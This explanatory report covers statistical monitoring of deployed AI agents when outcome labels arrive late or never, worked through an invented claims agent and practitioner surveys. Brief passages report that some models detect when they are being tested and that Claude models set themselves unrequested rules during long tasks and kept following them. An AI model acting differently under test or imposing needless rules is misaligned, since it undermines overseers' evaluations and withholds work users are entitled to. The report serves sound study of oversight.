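# Delayed and missing quality labels in the monitoring of deployed AI agents

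## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent's work, and what is a quality label?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's software. Organisations use agents to answer customers, triage software faults and prepare medical paperwork, and they want to know whether the work stays good after the first weeks. They need a monitor, which is a statistical procedure that tracks a measure of a deployed agent's work over time and raises an alarm when the measure worsens. The most important measure is whether each piece of work turned out well. For many tasks, organisations learn this late, and for some they never learn it, so the monitor has little or nothing to track.

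Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey that yielded data on 86 systems in production or in a pilot. They found that 68% of agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. One of the 20 teams runs an agent that prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, but it works autonomously within each subtask.

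### One claim, and what the log holds

In a simpler, invented case, an insurer uses an agent to settle 400 household claims a day. At 9:04 on a Monday in March, a claim comes in for a burst pipe and a ruined kitchen floor. The agent reads the customer's description and the plumber's invoice. It queries the policy database to check the cover, gets a timeout, and tries again. It then calls a tool that estimates repair costs, decides to pay $1,900 of the $2,600 claimed, and sends a letter. A log records the tool, input, reply and time for each step.

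By 9:07 the insurer knows that the run for this claim took three minutes and six steps, that one tool call failed, and that the language model cost eleven cents. The insurer can't tell from the log whether $1,900 was the right amount.

Commercial monitoring tools for agents collect much the same data. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) review 94 academic and practitioner sources. They list running time, the speed and errors of tool calls, and the cost of multi-step runs as the operational measures at the agent level. They also warn of silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses, but their quality falls. For example, an agent that underpaid every tenth customer would look healthy on these measures if it ran quickly, cheaply and without software errors.

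The outcome of a piece of work is what it finally leads to. For the kitchen floor, the outcome might be that the customer is paid correctly or underpaid by $700. A quality label is a recorded verdict on one piece of work (good, bad or a score), based on its outcome or on a trusted check, such as an experienced adjuster reworking the file. Much of the literature uses "ground truth" for roughly the same thing, but that term slightly overstates how reliable labels are, since a label will be wrong if the adjuster approves a bad decision.

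Label delay is the time between the agent's work and the arrival of its quality label. If the customer appeals in May and an ombudsman rules in September that the insurer owed the full $2,600, the label for that Monday morning's work arrives after a six-month delay. On any given day, the insurer therefore has a blind period, the recent stretch of work whose labels have not yet arrived.

Analysts group the work into cohorts, each made up of all the work done in one period or by one version of the agent, and track each cohort's labels as they come in. By the end of June, that Monday's cohort might have 40 labels out of 400. The kitchen floor, still in dispute, is then a censored case, meaning that its outcome had not occurred when observation stopped. The analyst knows only that the wait is more than three months.

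An insurer that cannot wait for the outcome can track a proxy, an early measure that stands in for it, such as the share of customers who write back angrily within a week. It can also use a model judge, a language model that scores the agent's output in place of a person. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 31 practitioners answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% on model judges, with many using both. The group is small and practices may have changed in the year since, but in the interviews, too, every team that used a model judge paired it with human review.

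If engineers then rewrite the agent's instructions whenever the angry letters increase, they have created a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, measures of the agent's past work change its later behaviour or the data later collected about it.

### The control chart

A control chart would suit the insurer if the insurer had the labels. Walter Shewhart developed the chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*, and factories have used it ever since. It plots a measure against time. A centre line marks the normal level, and two other lines mark how far the measure may vary by chance.

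For error rates the usual version is the p chart, where each point is the share of defective items in one batch. Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)*, a software manual, gives the limits as

p̄ ± 3 × √( p̄ (1 − p̄) / n )

where p̄ is the baseline error rate and n the number of items inspected in the batch. The square root is the standard deviation of the batch's error rate, the amount by which it typically varies through luck alone.

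Suppose the claims agent normally gets 4% of its decisions wrong and, for now, that the insurer learns of every error the same evening. With 400 claims a day, the standard deviation of the daily error rate is just under one percentage point, so the limits are about 1.1% and 6.9%. An ordinary day has around 16 errors. If there are 28, the error rate is 7%, which crosses the upper limit, so the monitor raises an alarm and someone investigates.

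The limits are set at three standard deviations mostly by custom. *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the probability that a point falls outside such limits by chance at 0.0027, if the measure follows a normal distribution. That is about one false alarm in 370 points. The page describes accepting a risk of this size as an arbitrary choice for management. The time between false alarms depends on how often a new point is added. The factory used as the case in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) produces 30 batches an hour, so it would have a false alarm about every twelve hours of production. The insurer, with one point a day, would have one about once a year.

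Tighter limits detect a fall in quality sooner but cause more false alarms. The detection time is the time between a real fall in quality and the monitor's alarm. If the agent's error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the insurer's upper limit at three standard deviations takes four to five days on average to trigger an alarm. With the limit at two standard deviations, the average drops to about two days, but false alarms increase from one or two a year to about one a month. Changing the limit can't remove this trade-off, but more labelled claims per point would ease it.

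The textbook figures also lean on assumptions that an agent's work may well break:

- Errors may be rare. NIST gives the case of a batch with 0.8 expected defects, where the chance of crossing the upper limit by luck is 0.009 instead of about 0.001.
- Bad days may cluster. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that, whatever the dependence between points, a chart with false-alarm probability α per point runs for at least (1 + 1/α)/2 points on average before a false alarm. For α = 0.0027 that guarantees about 186 points, half the usual 370.
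- The baseline may be young. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, derives the false-alarm rate when the baseline comes from only the last w points. With ten points and limits at three standard deviations, its formula gives nearly 2% per point, seven times the textbook rate.

The last of these will be a problem for anyone who has just released a new version of an agent and has only two weeks of history.

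### Two ways for the error rate to rise

A rise on the chart can come from a change in the tasks or in how well the agent does them. If 90% of the insurer's claims concern pipes, where the agent errs 3% of the time, and 10% concern roofs, where it errs 13% of the time, its overall error rate is the baseline of 4%.

After a storm, roofs make up 40% of the claims. The agent's error rates on pipe claims and on roof claims haven't changed, but its overall error rate rises to 7% because it receives more roof claims, which it handles badly. This is input drift, a change in the kind of tasks the agent receives.

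In another spring, without a storm, the mix of claims and the look of the files stay the same, but a court has ruled that policies must cover slow leaks, and the agent keeps refusing them. Its error rate on pipe claims doubles to a little over 6%, and the overall rate again reaches 7%. This is concept drift, a change in how often the agent does the same kind of task well, even if the tasks look the same.

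The chart shows the same rise in both springs, but the incoming files differ from the usual ones only after the storm. An analyst who watched the files and had no labels would notice the influx of roof files but see no sign of the court ruling.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, express the distinction in probabilities, where x is the input and y is the label. In input drift, which they call covariate shift, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x), the chance of each label given the input, stays fixed. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. The paper covers clinical prediction models and explicitly excludes language models, but its definitions require only an input and a label, so they also apply to agents. For an agent, y is best read as the verdict on its work, so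 a supplier's update to the underlying language model can also cause concept drift, even when nothing outside the agent has changed. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents' workflows.

### Testing before release, monitoring after it

Before releasing the agent, the insurer could have run it on 500 old claims that adjusters had already settled and compared its decisions with theirs. The verdicts in such a test exist before the agent starts. After release, the agent works on new claims, and their verdicts arrive later or not at all. Many teams lack even the evidence from before release. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions of the agent in live use.

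Even a good test before release does not make monitoring unnecessary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being tested. Tests also cannot cover later events, such as a court ruling issued after the test.

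### No label, no point on the chart

IBM's *p Chart* defines each point on a p chart as the number of defective units divided by the number inspected, so only claims that someone has checked count. The insurer's agent handled 400 claims on that Monday. If adjusters have checked 20 of them, n is 20, the upper limit rises to 17%, and the agent must get four of the 20 wrong to trigger the alarm. If nobody has checked any, the chart has no point for that day. Entering the unchecked claims as correct would be worse than leaving the gap, because the newest days would then always look the best.

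People who monitor AI systems for a living name this as an obstacle. For the NIST report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with federal staff, one with outside experts and a large one with members of NIST's AI consortium. Rao and colleagues then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by type of monitoring and type of difficulty. One type is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. They list missing high-quality ground truth datasets as a barrier to it, where "barrier" means a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. They list the burden of tracking performance over long periods as a related barrier.

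This is good evidence that practitioners feel the problem, but weaker evidence of its size. The report collects views and does not measure how many deployed systems lack labels or for how long. Its quotations come from notes taken at the workshops, and it gives total attendance as over 250, although its separate counts add up to 216. Its source for the statement that labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" is a paper by Dolin and colleagues about clinical prediction, not agents.

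Two other sources support this, though. Pan and colleagues report from their interviews that most agents work without fast automatic signals of correctness. In their insurance example, feedback comes only through later consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report unavailable ground truth as a difficulty, and eight offer some remedy, generally a proxy measure. The review lists how far those proxies can be trusted as an open problem.

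## Why do the outcomes of an agent's work arrive late or never?

A quality label for a piece of an agent's work depends on three events. The work has to have its effect in the world, someone has to notice the effect and judge it, and someone has to link that judgment back to the run that did the work and to the version of the agent that was live at the time. Each event takes time, so

label delay = outcome time + noticing time + linking time

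In the kitchen floor case, the agent decides to pay $1,900 on Monday 9 March. Nobody has lost anything yet. The customer has the floor replaced, and the last bill arrives on 20 April. The repairs have cost $2,600, as claimed, so the customer is $700 short. This outcome comes 42 days after the agent's decision, and the insurer doesn't know about it. Noticing and judging it takes another 134 days. The customer appeals on 11 May, the insurer stands by its decision, and on 1 September the ombudsman rules that the insurer owed the full amount.

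The insurer's legal department receives the ruling in a letter marked with the ombudsman's own case number, pays the $700 and closes the file. The monitor can use the ruling only after someone has matched that case number to the claim, the claim to the run that began at 9:04, and the run to a version of the agent. An analyst does this on 21 September, 20 days after the ruling and 196 days after the decision.

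The insurer can reduce the time it takes to notice a problem and link it to the agent's run. An adjuster who reworks the file on the evening of 9 March supplies a label without waiting for the bill or the appeal. If the system stores the run's identifier and the agent's version next to the claim number from the start, matching the letter to the run takes minutes. But the insurer can't make the last bill come sooner, and some benefits are inherently slow to appear. Pan and colleagues note that reduced risk, unlike saved staff time, can be measured only after a long period of validation.

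Linking a result to a version of the agent is also difficult. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a supplier updates the underlying language model and the agent then plans and uses its tools differently, although the team has changed none of its own code, prompts or tools. If the insurer logs only its own version number, it will put claims from before and after such an update in the same cohort.

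*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives each case its own label delay, Δ. The delay may be constant, as when a team audits all its work on a fixed cycle, or random, as when a label depends on whether and when a customer complains. The paper also adopts an older classification based on whether labels arrive immediately or late and whether every case eventually gets one. The insurer's labels arrive late, and some cases never get one.

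For a case that nobody ever audits, Δ is infinite. The sum above is infinite if any of its terms is, so if nobody notices the underpayment, it doesn't matter how fast the analyst could have linked it. The paper still records separately whether a case is audited at all, because how cases come to be audited determines how much the labelled ones differ from the rest. If 12 of Monday's 400 customers appeal and half of them win, the error rate among the labelled claims is 50%, while the agent's true rate may be the usual 4%.

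### Why some labels never come

The simplest reason is that nobody checks the agent's work. If an adjuster needs half an hour to rework a claim, reworking 400 claims a day takes 200 hours, which is full-time work for 25 adjusters. An insurer that employed 25 adjusters to check the agent would have little reason to run it.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) had too few annotators to label every case in its experiments. Instead, experts explained the logic of each decision step by step, and the researchers turned it into a program, checked the program with the experts and ran it on historical cases. This produced labels without anyone having to label each case by hand, but the program needed complete historical records. Live data can have gaps and arrive in a different format, so the program couldn't be used in production. The method also requires that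 experts can write down what a correct answer is, which is easier for a threshold on a dashboard than for a fair settlement.

Some errors cost each person too little for anyone to report. If the claims agent underpaid every customer by $3, the insurer would withhold $1,200 a day, or nearly $440,000 a year, but no customer would appeal. Only someone who added up the payments would find the error. Work that an agent leaves out is also hard to notice. A citizen who never gets a letter, for example, may not know that one was due. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents in public-service scenarios, names omitted work as a near-term risk, along with documents that contradict the records.

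Many steps or agents can also share one outcome, so that the run as a whole has a label but its steps have none. The ombudsman's ruling settles what the insurer owed for the kitchen floor, but not whether the agent misread the invoice or the cost tool returned the price of a cheaper floor. Reading the log may not help either. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes an early wrong decision that spreads through the later steps, each of which adds evidence derived from it, until the output looks coherent but is systematically wrong.

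Even when practitioners have results, they can struggle to trace a failure to its cause. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, though not all of the products were agents. The interviewees collected evaluation data but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model.

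Outcomes also depend on people. Many of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied prepare work for an expert who makes the final decision. If an adjuster corrects the $1,900 before the letter goes out, the customer receives the right amount even though the agent's work was bad. A monitor that tracks only outcomes would credit the agent with the adjuster's correction. The insurer can avoid this by recording the agent's proposal and the adjuster's edit separately.

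In other cases experts do check the work but disagree on what is good. In *Read and Ignore*, seven practitioners from four public-service domains rated files that agents had written. They scored most of the files low in substance, but the paper reports that raters agree only moderately on substance. The institution choosing a model therefore relied on what it could check against the records. It counted contradictions and invalid actions as failures and boilerplate as a drawback. It picked one of the least productive models because none of the files that model wrote in the test contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. This is a sensible way to choose, but it leaves substance without a dependable label.

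A label can also exist but be unavailable because the record is in a customer's system or is private. Of the 20 agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews, 15 serve outside companies. A firm that sells a claims agent to insurers can see the agent's runs, but the insurers hold the appeals and rulings, and the firm may need a contract to get them. Privacy also limits access. On a survey question that fewer than 30 respondents answered, 69% said their agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data.

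Finally, an agent's decision can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the decision was correct. For example, if an agent refuses a loan, no one can observe whether the applicant would have defaulted.

### How long different tasks take

Most published waiting times for outcomes come from older kinds of model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) collects several broad ranges for fraud detection, insurance and medicine, largely from earlier literature. None of them comes from agents. The table compares them with what is known about agents at similar tasks.

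| Task | Typical delay | Who produces the label | Share of cases that get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Not known | Customers, staff or expert reviewers | Not known |
| Card fraud | Days or weeks; 120 days or more is a common observation window (Solozobov) | Cardholders who report charges they did not make | Not known |
| Insurance | Months to years (Solozobov) | Whoever records the later loss or the delayed approval | Not known |
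| Lending | Days to months, a range for fraud, credit and clinical models together (Solozobov) | The lender, from the borrower's repayments | Only accepted or flagged applications (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*); percentage not known |
| Code | Not known; tests give an early verdict, later faults take longer | Compiler and test suite at first, users and engineers later | Not known |
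| Research | Not known | Experts who verify the result | Not known |
| Medical decisions | Months or years (Solozobov) | Clinicians who record the patient's later course | Not known |

The lending range looks too short, since a borrower with a five-year loan can default in the fourth year. The insurance range is also imprecise, since the times to settle a claim for a burst pipe and one for a disputed injury may differ by years.

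The last column determines how many points a monitor's chart will ever have, but no percentage was found for any of the seven tasks. Card fraud analysts partly avoid the problem of missing labels through a convention. Solozobov describes how, once cardholders have had time to react, analysts can assume that they know the labels of the remaining transactions. In practice, they treat a payment as genuine if the cardholder hasn't disputed it. This is reasonable when cardholders can read their statements and recognise purchases they didn't make.

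It would be much less reasonable for the claims agent. The customer with the kitchen floor knows how much the insurer paid, but probably not how much the policy required it to pay. If the insurer labeled every claim without an appeal after 120 days as correct, all 400 of Monday's claims would have a label, but many of the underpaid ones would be labeled correct.

### What teams that run agents report

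*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, offers the closest look at how teams cope. Groups of two to five researchers held the 20 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each, and at least three researchers independently coded each set of notes. The researchers sent out a survey of 47 optional questions between late July and late October 2025 through a summit at Berkeley, an industry meetup, an online course and their own networks. The 86 systems in the results come from 306 valid responses.

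According to the paper's abstract, 74% of agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The data don't support "primarily", because respondents could tick several methods, and a tick shows only that a team uses human checks. The 74% represents 23 of the 31 people who answered. Even if their agents were a random sample of all deployed agents, the true share could be between about 57% and 86%.

Human evaluation can also mean an engineer deciding whether to carry out an agent's suggested fix for a fault in a running service. The engineer's approval is a label of sorts, but it arrives before the fix is applied, so it shows only that the fix looked right to the engineer. The engineer may learn a week later that the fix didn't last.

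One agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. Its mistakes would show up as financial losses and late approvals, but the team can't wait for those. No public data existed for the task, so the team needed months to collect and label its own. In live use, a model judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The team gets early labels for these responses, but no expert reviews the remaining high-scoring ones.

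Two coding agents in the same study get feedback much faster. One migrates code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and the other makes database queries more efficient. A compiler and a test suite check their work, so the teams can try a change, see the result and try again. Pan and colleagues call this a rare case among the agents they studied. The Spark agent is also the only one of the 20 allowed to explore without a fixed workflow. It works in an isolated copy of the system, and automatic checks run before any change goes in. One agent is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a team would give an agent more freedom when the team learns of mistakes quickly.

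A passing result is still only as good a label as the test that produced it. Lyu and colleagues found that in teams building software-engineering agents, tests can become the standard of correctness simply because they exist. A test suite will pass a change that breaks something nobody thought to test, and the fault may surface months later in use. Coding agents therefore have an early, narrow label from tests and a later label from use that is closer to what the user cares about.

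The contrast may also have shaped which agents get built. Of 66 survey respondents, 80% said they had built their agent to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because some benefits are hard to verify, whereas the time an agent saves is easy to measure. If they are right, their sample leans towards work that gives some kind of quick feedback, and missing labels would be a bigger problem in the tasks that firms have so far not given to agents.

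Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed younger companies in *AlphaEval*, a paper that mainly presents a benchmark of 94 test tasks drawn from the business of seven companies. They use the survey to argue that such a benchmark is needed. They invited 50 AI product companies, all tied to one startup accelerator, and 27 took part in December 2025 and January 2026. Eight of the 27 were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot.

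Seven of the 27 companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied only on a small set of model examples that someone inspected by hand. Three had a structured test set with automated scoring, and six fed the results of live comparisons between versions back into development. In 19 companies, developers tested the product as a side task. Three companies depended entirely on user feedback after release.

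The survey also asked whether companies felt confident that a new version was better after they changed a model or prompt. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence, two reported none and seven reported high confidence. Lu and colleagues attribute the low confidence to a lack of reliable ways to evaluate. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that late outcomes are the cause, because a company without criteria for good work couldn't label a case even if the outcome arrived the next day.

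LangChain, which sells software for building and observing agents, ran a larger survey at about the same time. Its *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses over two weeks in November and December 2025. Of the respondents with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability, meaning tools that show what the agent does, but only 44.8% evaluated its live work. So at least 49% had observability tools but did not score any live output. Some of this group were among the 22.8% who did no evaluation of any kind. Among organisations that did evaluate, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges.

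None of these groups is a random sample of the organisations that run agents. The accelerator's companies were young, and 63% of LangChain's respondents worked in technology. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and needed their companies' permission to take part. Secrecy narrows such samples further. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers who use software agents, reports that non-disclosure agreements and fear of competitors made developers at other firms reluctant to join. A study of agents in production also misses those that companies have already withdrawn, perhaps in some cases because nobody could tell whether they worked.

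The percentages are therefore a poor guide to agents in general, and Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat theirs as fixed estimates of prevalence. The accounts of how labels come about generalize better. In most companies, the feedback an insurance agent receives will depend on later losses and approvals, regardless of how the interviewees were recruited. The finding that human review is more common than model judges is also somewhat more credible because it appears in both Pan and colleagues' survey and LangChain's, which recruited respondents in different ways.

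Practice has probably changed since 2025. Lyu and colleagues conducted interviews between February and May 2026 and found that teams increasingly define their evaluation early and use it to guide development. Their sample is also narrow. Of the 20 interviewees, 15 work at large technology companies, and all 20 build agents for software work, where tests are readily available. Unreliable evaluation signals are still among the six main challenges the study reports.

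Better monitoring tools won't necessarily solve the problem, because few have been tested in live use. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine evaluate it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from non-academic publications and vendors' claims. The surveys by Lu and colleagues and by LangChain don't even report how long a team waits to learn the outcome of an agent's work.

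## What does a delay do to a monitor's alarms?

A monitor that tracks quality labels can't react to a fall in quality until labels from the bad period arrive. It then needs enough of them to tell a real fall from bad luck. If every label takes equally long to arrive,

detection time = label delay + time to collect enough labels

Suppose a larger insurer than the one in the kitchen floor example has an agent that settles 1,000 claims a day and normally gets 5% of them wrong. The insurer tracks a random sample of 50 of each day's claims until their outcomes are known, so each day's work eventually yields 50 labels. One morning, an update raises the agent's error rate to 8%.

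The analyst wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and that catches a rise to 8% nine times out of ten. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power. The number of labels it needs is

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the raised one. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with a probability of 5% and 1.282 with a probability of 10%, which is how the two accepted risks enter the formula. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the bracket comes to (0.358 + 0.348) / 0.03, or about 23.5, and its square is about 554. At 50 labels a day, the insurer needs 12 days of them.

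The faulty agent makes 30 extra errors a day. With instant labels, the alarm comes on day 12, after about 360 extra errors. With a 90-day delay, the labels for the first 12 days of bad work aren't complete until day 102, after about 3,060 extra errors.

| Labels from each day's work | Label delay | Alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | Day 12 | 360 |
| 50 | 30 days | Day 42 | 1,260 |
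| 50 | 90 days | Day 102 | 3,060 |
| 1,000 | 90 days | Day 91 | 2,730 |

As the last row shows, when the delay is 90 days, labelling every claim instead of one in twenty would bring the alarm forward by only 11 days, while shortening the delay to 30 days would bring it forward by 60. The extra labels make a much larger relative difference when labels are instant, moving the alarm from day 12 to day 1.

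Smaller changes need many more labels to detect, because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes nearly 4,400 labels, or 88 days' worth. With the 90-day delay, the alarm would come on day 178.

The errors also continue after the alarm until someone repairs the agent. Solozobov notes that banks and similar institutions add a deployment delay because they must check and validate software changes by hand. Together with the label delay, this can extend the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or more.

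### When the agent changes faster than its labels arrive

Suppose the insurer releases a new version of its agent every month, on days 30, 60 and 90. The alarm on day 102 then concerns a faulty version that the insurer stopped using on day 30.

If the release on day 30 happened to remove the fault, the agent made 900 extra errors and the alarm comes 72 days after the last of them. If the later versions inherited the fault, the alarm is still useful, but the analyst has no labels for the version now in use, which has been live for 12 days. Its first labels are due around day 180.

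A version must stay live longer than the label delay to receive any labels while it is live. It must stay live longer than the delay and the collection time combined, which is 102 days here, for an alarm to arrive in time to stop it.

Suppliers of language models may not leave that much time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor 69 days later, on November 9. A 90-day label for work that an agent did with Fable 5.1 on September 1 would arrive on November 30, three weeks after the successor. A firm might stay on the older model for a while, but its agent would then be using a model that the supplier had already improved on.

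The software around a model can change much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes into the claude.ai website and desktop app in two weeks, mostly to make them faster, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). The team says none of the changes caused an incident for customers, and it tried the riskiest ones on employees first. Still, if an outcome-based monitor had raised an alarm about work from the middle of those two weeks, engineers with only the date to go on would have had hundreds of changes to check.

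Some faults outlast the version in which they first appear. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic attributed part of a wave of complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude sets itself extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company found this in two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. An analyst can pool labels from several versions to reach 554 sooner when they share a fault like this one, but if only one version has the fault, pooling dilutes the evidence with labels from work it did not affect.

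A gradual release limits the damage instead. The insurer could give a new version 100 of the 1,000 daily claims. A rise to 8% then causes three extra errors a day, or about 306 by the alarm on day 102. The alarm comes that early only if all 50 daily labels come from those 100 claims. If the insurer keeps sampling from all 1,000, only about five labels a day cover the new version. Collecting 554 labels then takes 111 days, and the alarm comes on day 201.

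### Checking every day

The 12-day test is awkward to use for monitoring because the analyst has to fix the number of labels beforehand and look only once. It also assumes that the count starts on the day the fault begins, which nobody knows in advance.

Repeating the 5% test every evening on all the labels so far adds another chance of a false alarm each time. After 12 evenings, the probability of at least one false alarm is a little under 20%, and it approaches certainty if the analyst continues indefinitely.

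A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. One simple version keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes with every label:

- If the agent made an error, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6.
- If the agent was right, the analyst multiplies it by 0.92 / 0.95, or about 0.968.

Each factor is the probability of that label at the raised error rate of 8%, divided by its probability at the normal rate of 5%. The score therefore grows when the labels fit the raised rate better. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

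While the true error rate is still 5%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92 / 0.95) = 1. It behaves like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt. If the gambler starts with $1, they have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the test, no matter how often the analyst checks the score.

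After the error rate has risen to 8%, a typical day has four errors among 50 labels, which multiplies the score by about 1.5. The score passes 20 after eight such days. The sequential test takes about eight days on average, compared with 12 for the fixed test. But its waiting time varies a lot, and in roughly a fifth of cases it takes longer than 12 days.

Solozobov considers a wider family of such methods, called safe anytime-valid inference, promising for monitoring. These methods give results that remain valid whenever the analyst stops, for whatever reason.

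The running score is slow to detect a fault that starts after a long healthy period. At an error rate of 5% the score tends to shrink from day to day, and after a quiet month it is usually below 0.001, so a new fault has to raise it a long way before it triggers an alarm. A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a CUSUM chart. The monitor then reacts quickly at any time, but the chance of a false alarm over its lifetime is no longer limited to 5%. False alarms recur occasionally, as on the control chart, and the analyst chooses a threshold high enough to make them rare.

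A better statistical test shortens only the collection time. With a 90-day delay, the sequential test moves the average alarm from day 102 to about day 98.

### Why the first labels mislead

We have assumed so far that every label takes exactly 90 days. In practice, some arrive in a week and others in a year, and the delay often depends on whether the work was good.

An underpaid customer may complain within days, while the insurer counts a payment as correct only after the deadline for appeals has passed. On day 20, a cohort of 1,000 claims might have 15 upheld complaints and no confirmed successes, which makes the error rate among labelled claims 100% even though the agent may be working as well as ever.

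The reverse happens with a customer-service agent. Satisfied customers click "solved" the same evening, while customers whose problem returns write again weeks later. If 600 people have clicked and three have complained on the first evening, the measured error rate is 0.5%. The newest cohort always looks excellent, and its error rate rises as later complaints arrive. A control chart that plots whatever labels have arrived would raise an alarm every day for the insurer and perhaps never for the customer-service team.

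Comparing cohorts at the same age removes much of this distortion. The analyst compares what the insurer knew about March's claims after 30 days with what it knows about June's claims after 30 days. To estimate the final number of errors, the analyst can also divide by the share that is usually known at that age:

estimated errors = errors known so far / share usually known by this age

Suppose customers eventually report every error, and in past cohorts the insurer knew of 40% of the errors by day 30. If a new cohort of 1,000 claims has 20 known errors on day 30, the estimated total is 20 / 0.40 = 50 errors, or 5% of the claims. This estimate is rough because a count of 20 varies a good deal by chance, and a 95% interval runs from about 31 to 77 errors. Actuaries use much the same reasoning to estimate how many accidents have happened but not yet been reported.

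The larger danger is that the 40% no longer holds. If the insurer has added a complaint button to its app, it may now learn of 60% of errors by day 30. The same 20 reports would then correspond to about 33 errors. An analyst who still divides by 0.40 will conclude that the agent is working as usual, when it has improved.

The same mistake can cause a false alarm. An agent that still makes 50 errors per cohort will have 30 known errors on day 30 if customers use the new button. An agent whose error rate has risen to 8% will have 32 if customers don't use it. These counts are too close to distinguish the two cases from a single cohort on day 30. The difference shows later, because 20 more reports are due in the first case and 48 in the second. Reworking a small random sample of claims would reveal the difference sooner, since the result doesn't depend on how quickly customers complain.

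The insurer also can't keep the 40% up to date, because it can calculate the share only from cohorts whose errors have all surfaced. If that takes six months, the figure describes how customers complained at least six months ago, about an agent that is several versions old.

### Using the cases that are still open

Waiting for complete cohorts means ignoring the data already available from newer ones. A claim that has gone 30 days without a reported error is censored, but it still provides information about those 30 days. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical survival studies, uses this partial information. Researchers also use the estimate to study how long code lasts before someone changes it.

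Suppose the insurer has three cohorts of 100 claims each, now 30, 60 and 90 days old. Customers have reported two errors in the youngest cohort, four in the middle one and seven in the oldest. The analyst divides the time since the decision into periods and, for each period, counts only the claims that had no reported error at its start and that the insurer has observed throughout it.

| Time since the decision | Claims counted | New errors | Share with no new error | Share with no error so far |
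|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 300 | 6 | 294/300 = 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Days 31–60 | 196 | 4 | 192/196 = 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Days 61–90 | 96 | 3 | 93/96 = 0.969 | 0.930 |

The last column multiplies the shares together. Written as a formula, with dᵢ new errors among nᵢ claims at each step, the share of claims with no reported error by time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

The full method does the same calculation each time a customer reports an error instead of every 30 days. In this example, customers report an error in an estimated 7% of claims within 90 days. Dividing the 13 reported errors by the 300 claims would give 4.3%, which is too low because customers in two of the cohorts have had less than 90 days to report errors.

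The estimate assumes that the younger claims will behave as the older ones did at the same age, which is what a monitor is supposed to check. If the newest cohort comes from a faulty version, mixing it with two healthy ones hides the fault. An analyst should therefore draw a separate curve for each version and compare the curves at the same age, although the newest version's curve stops at day 30.

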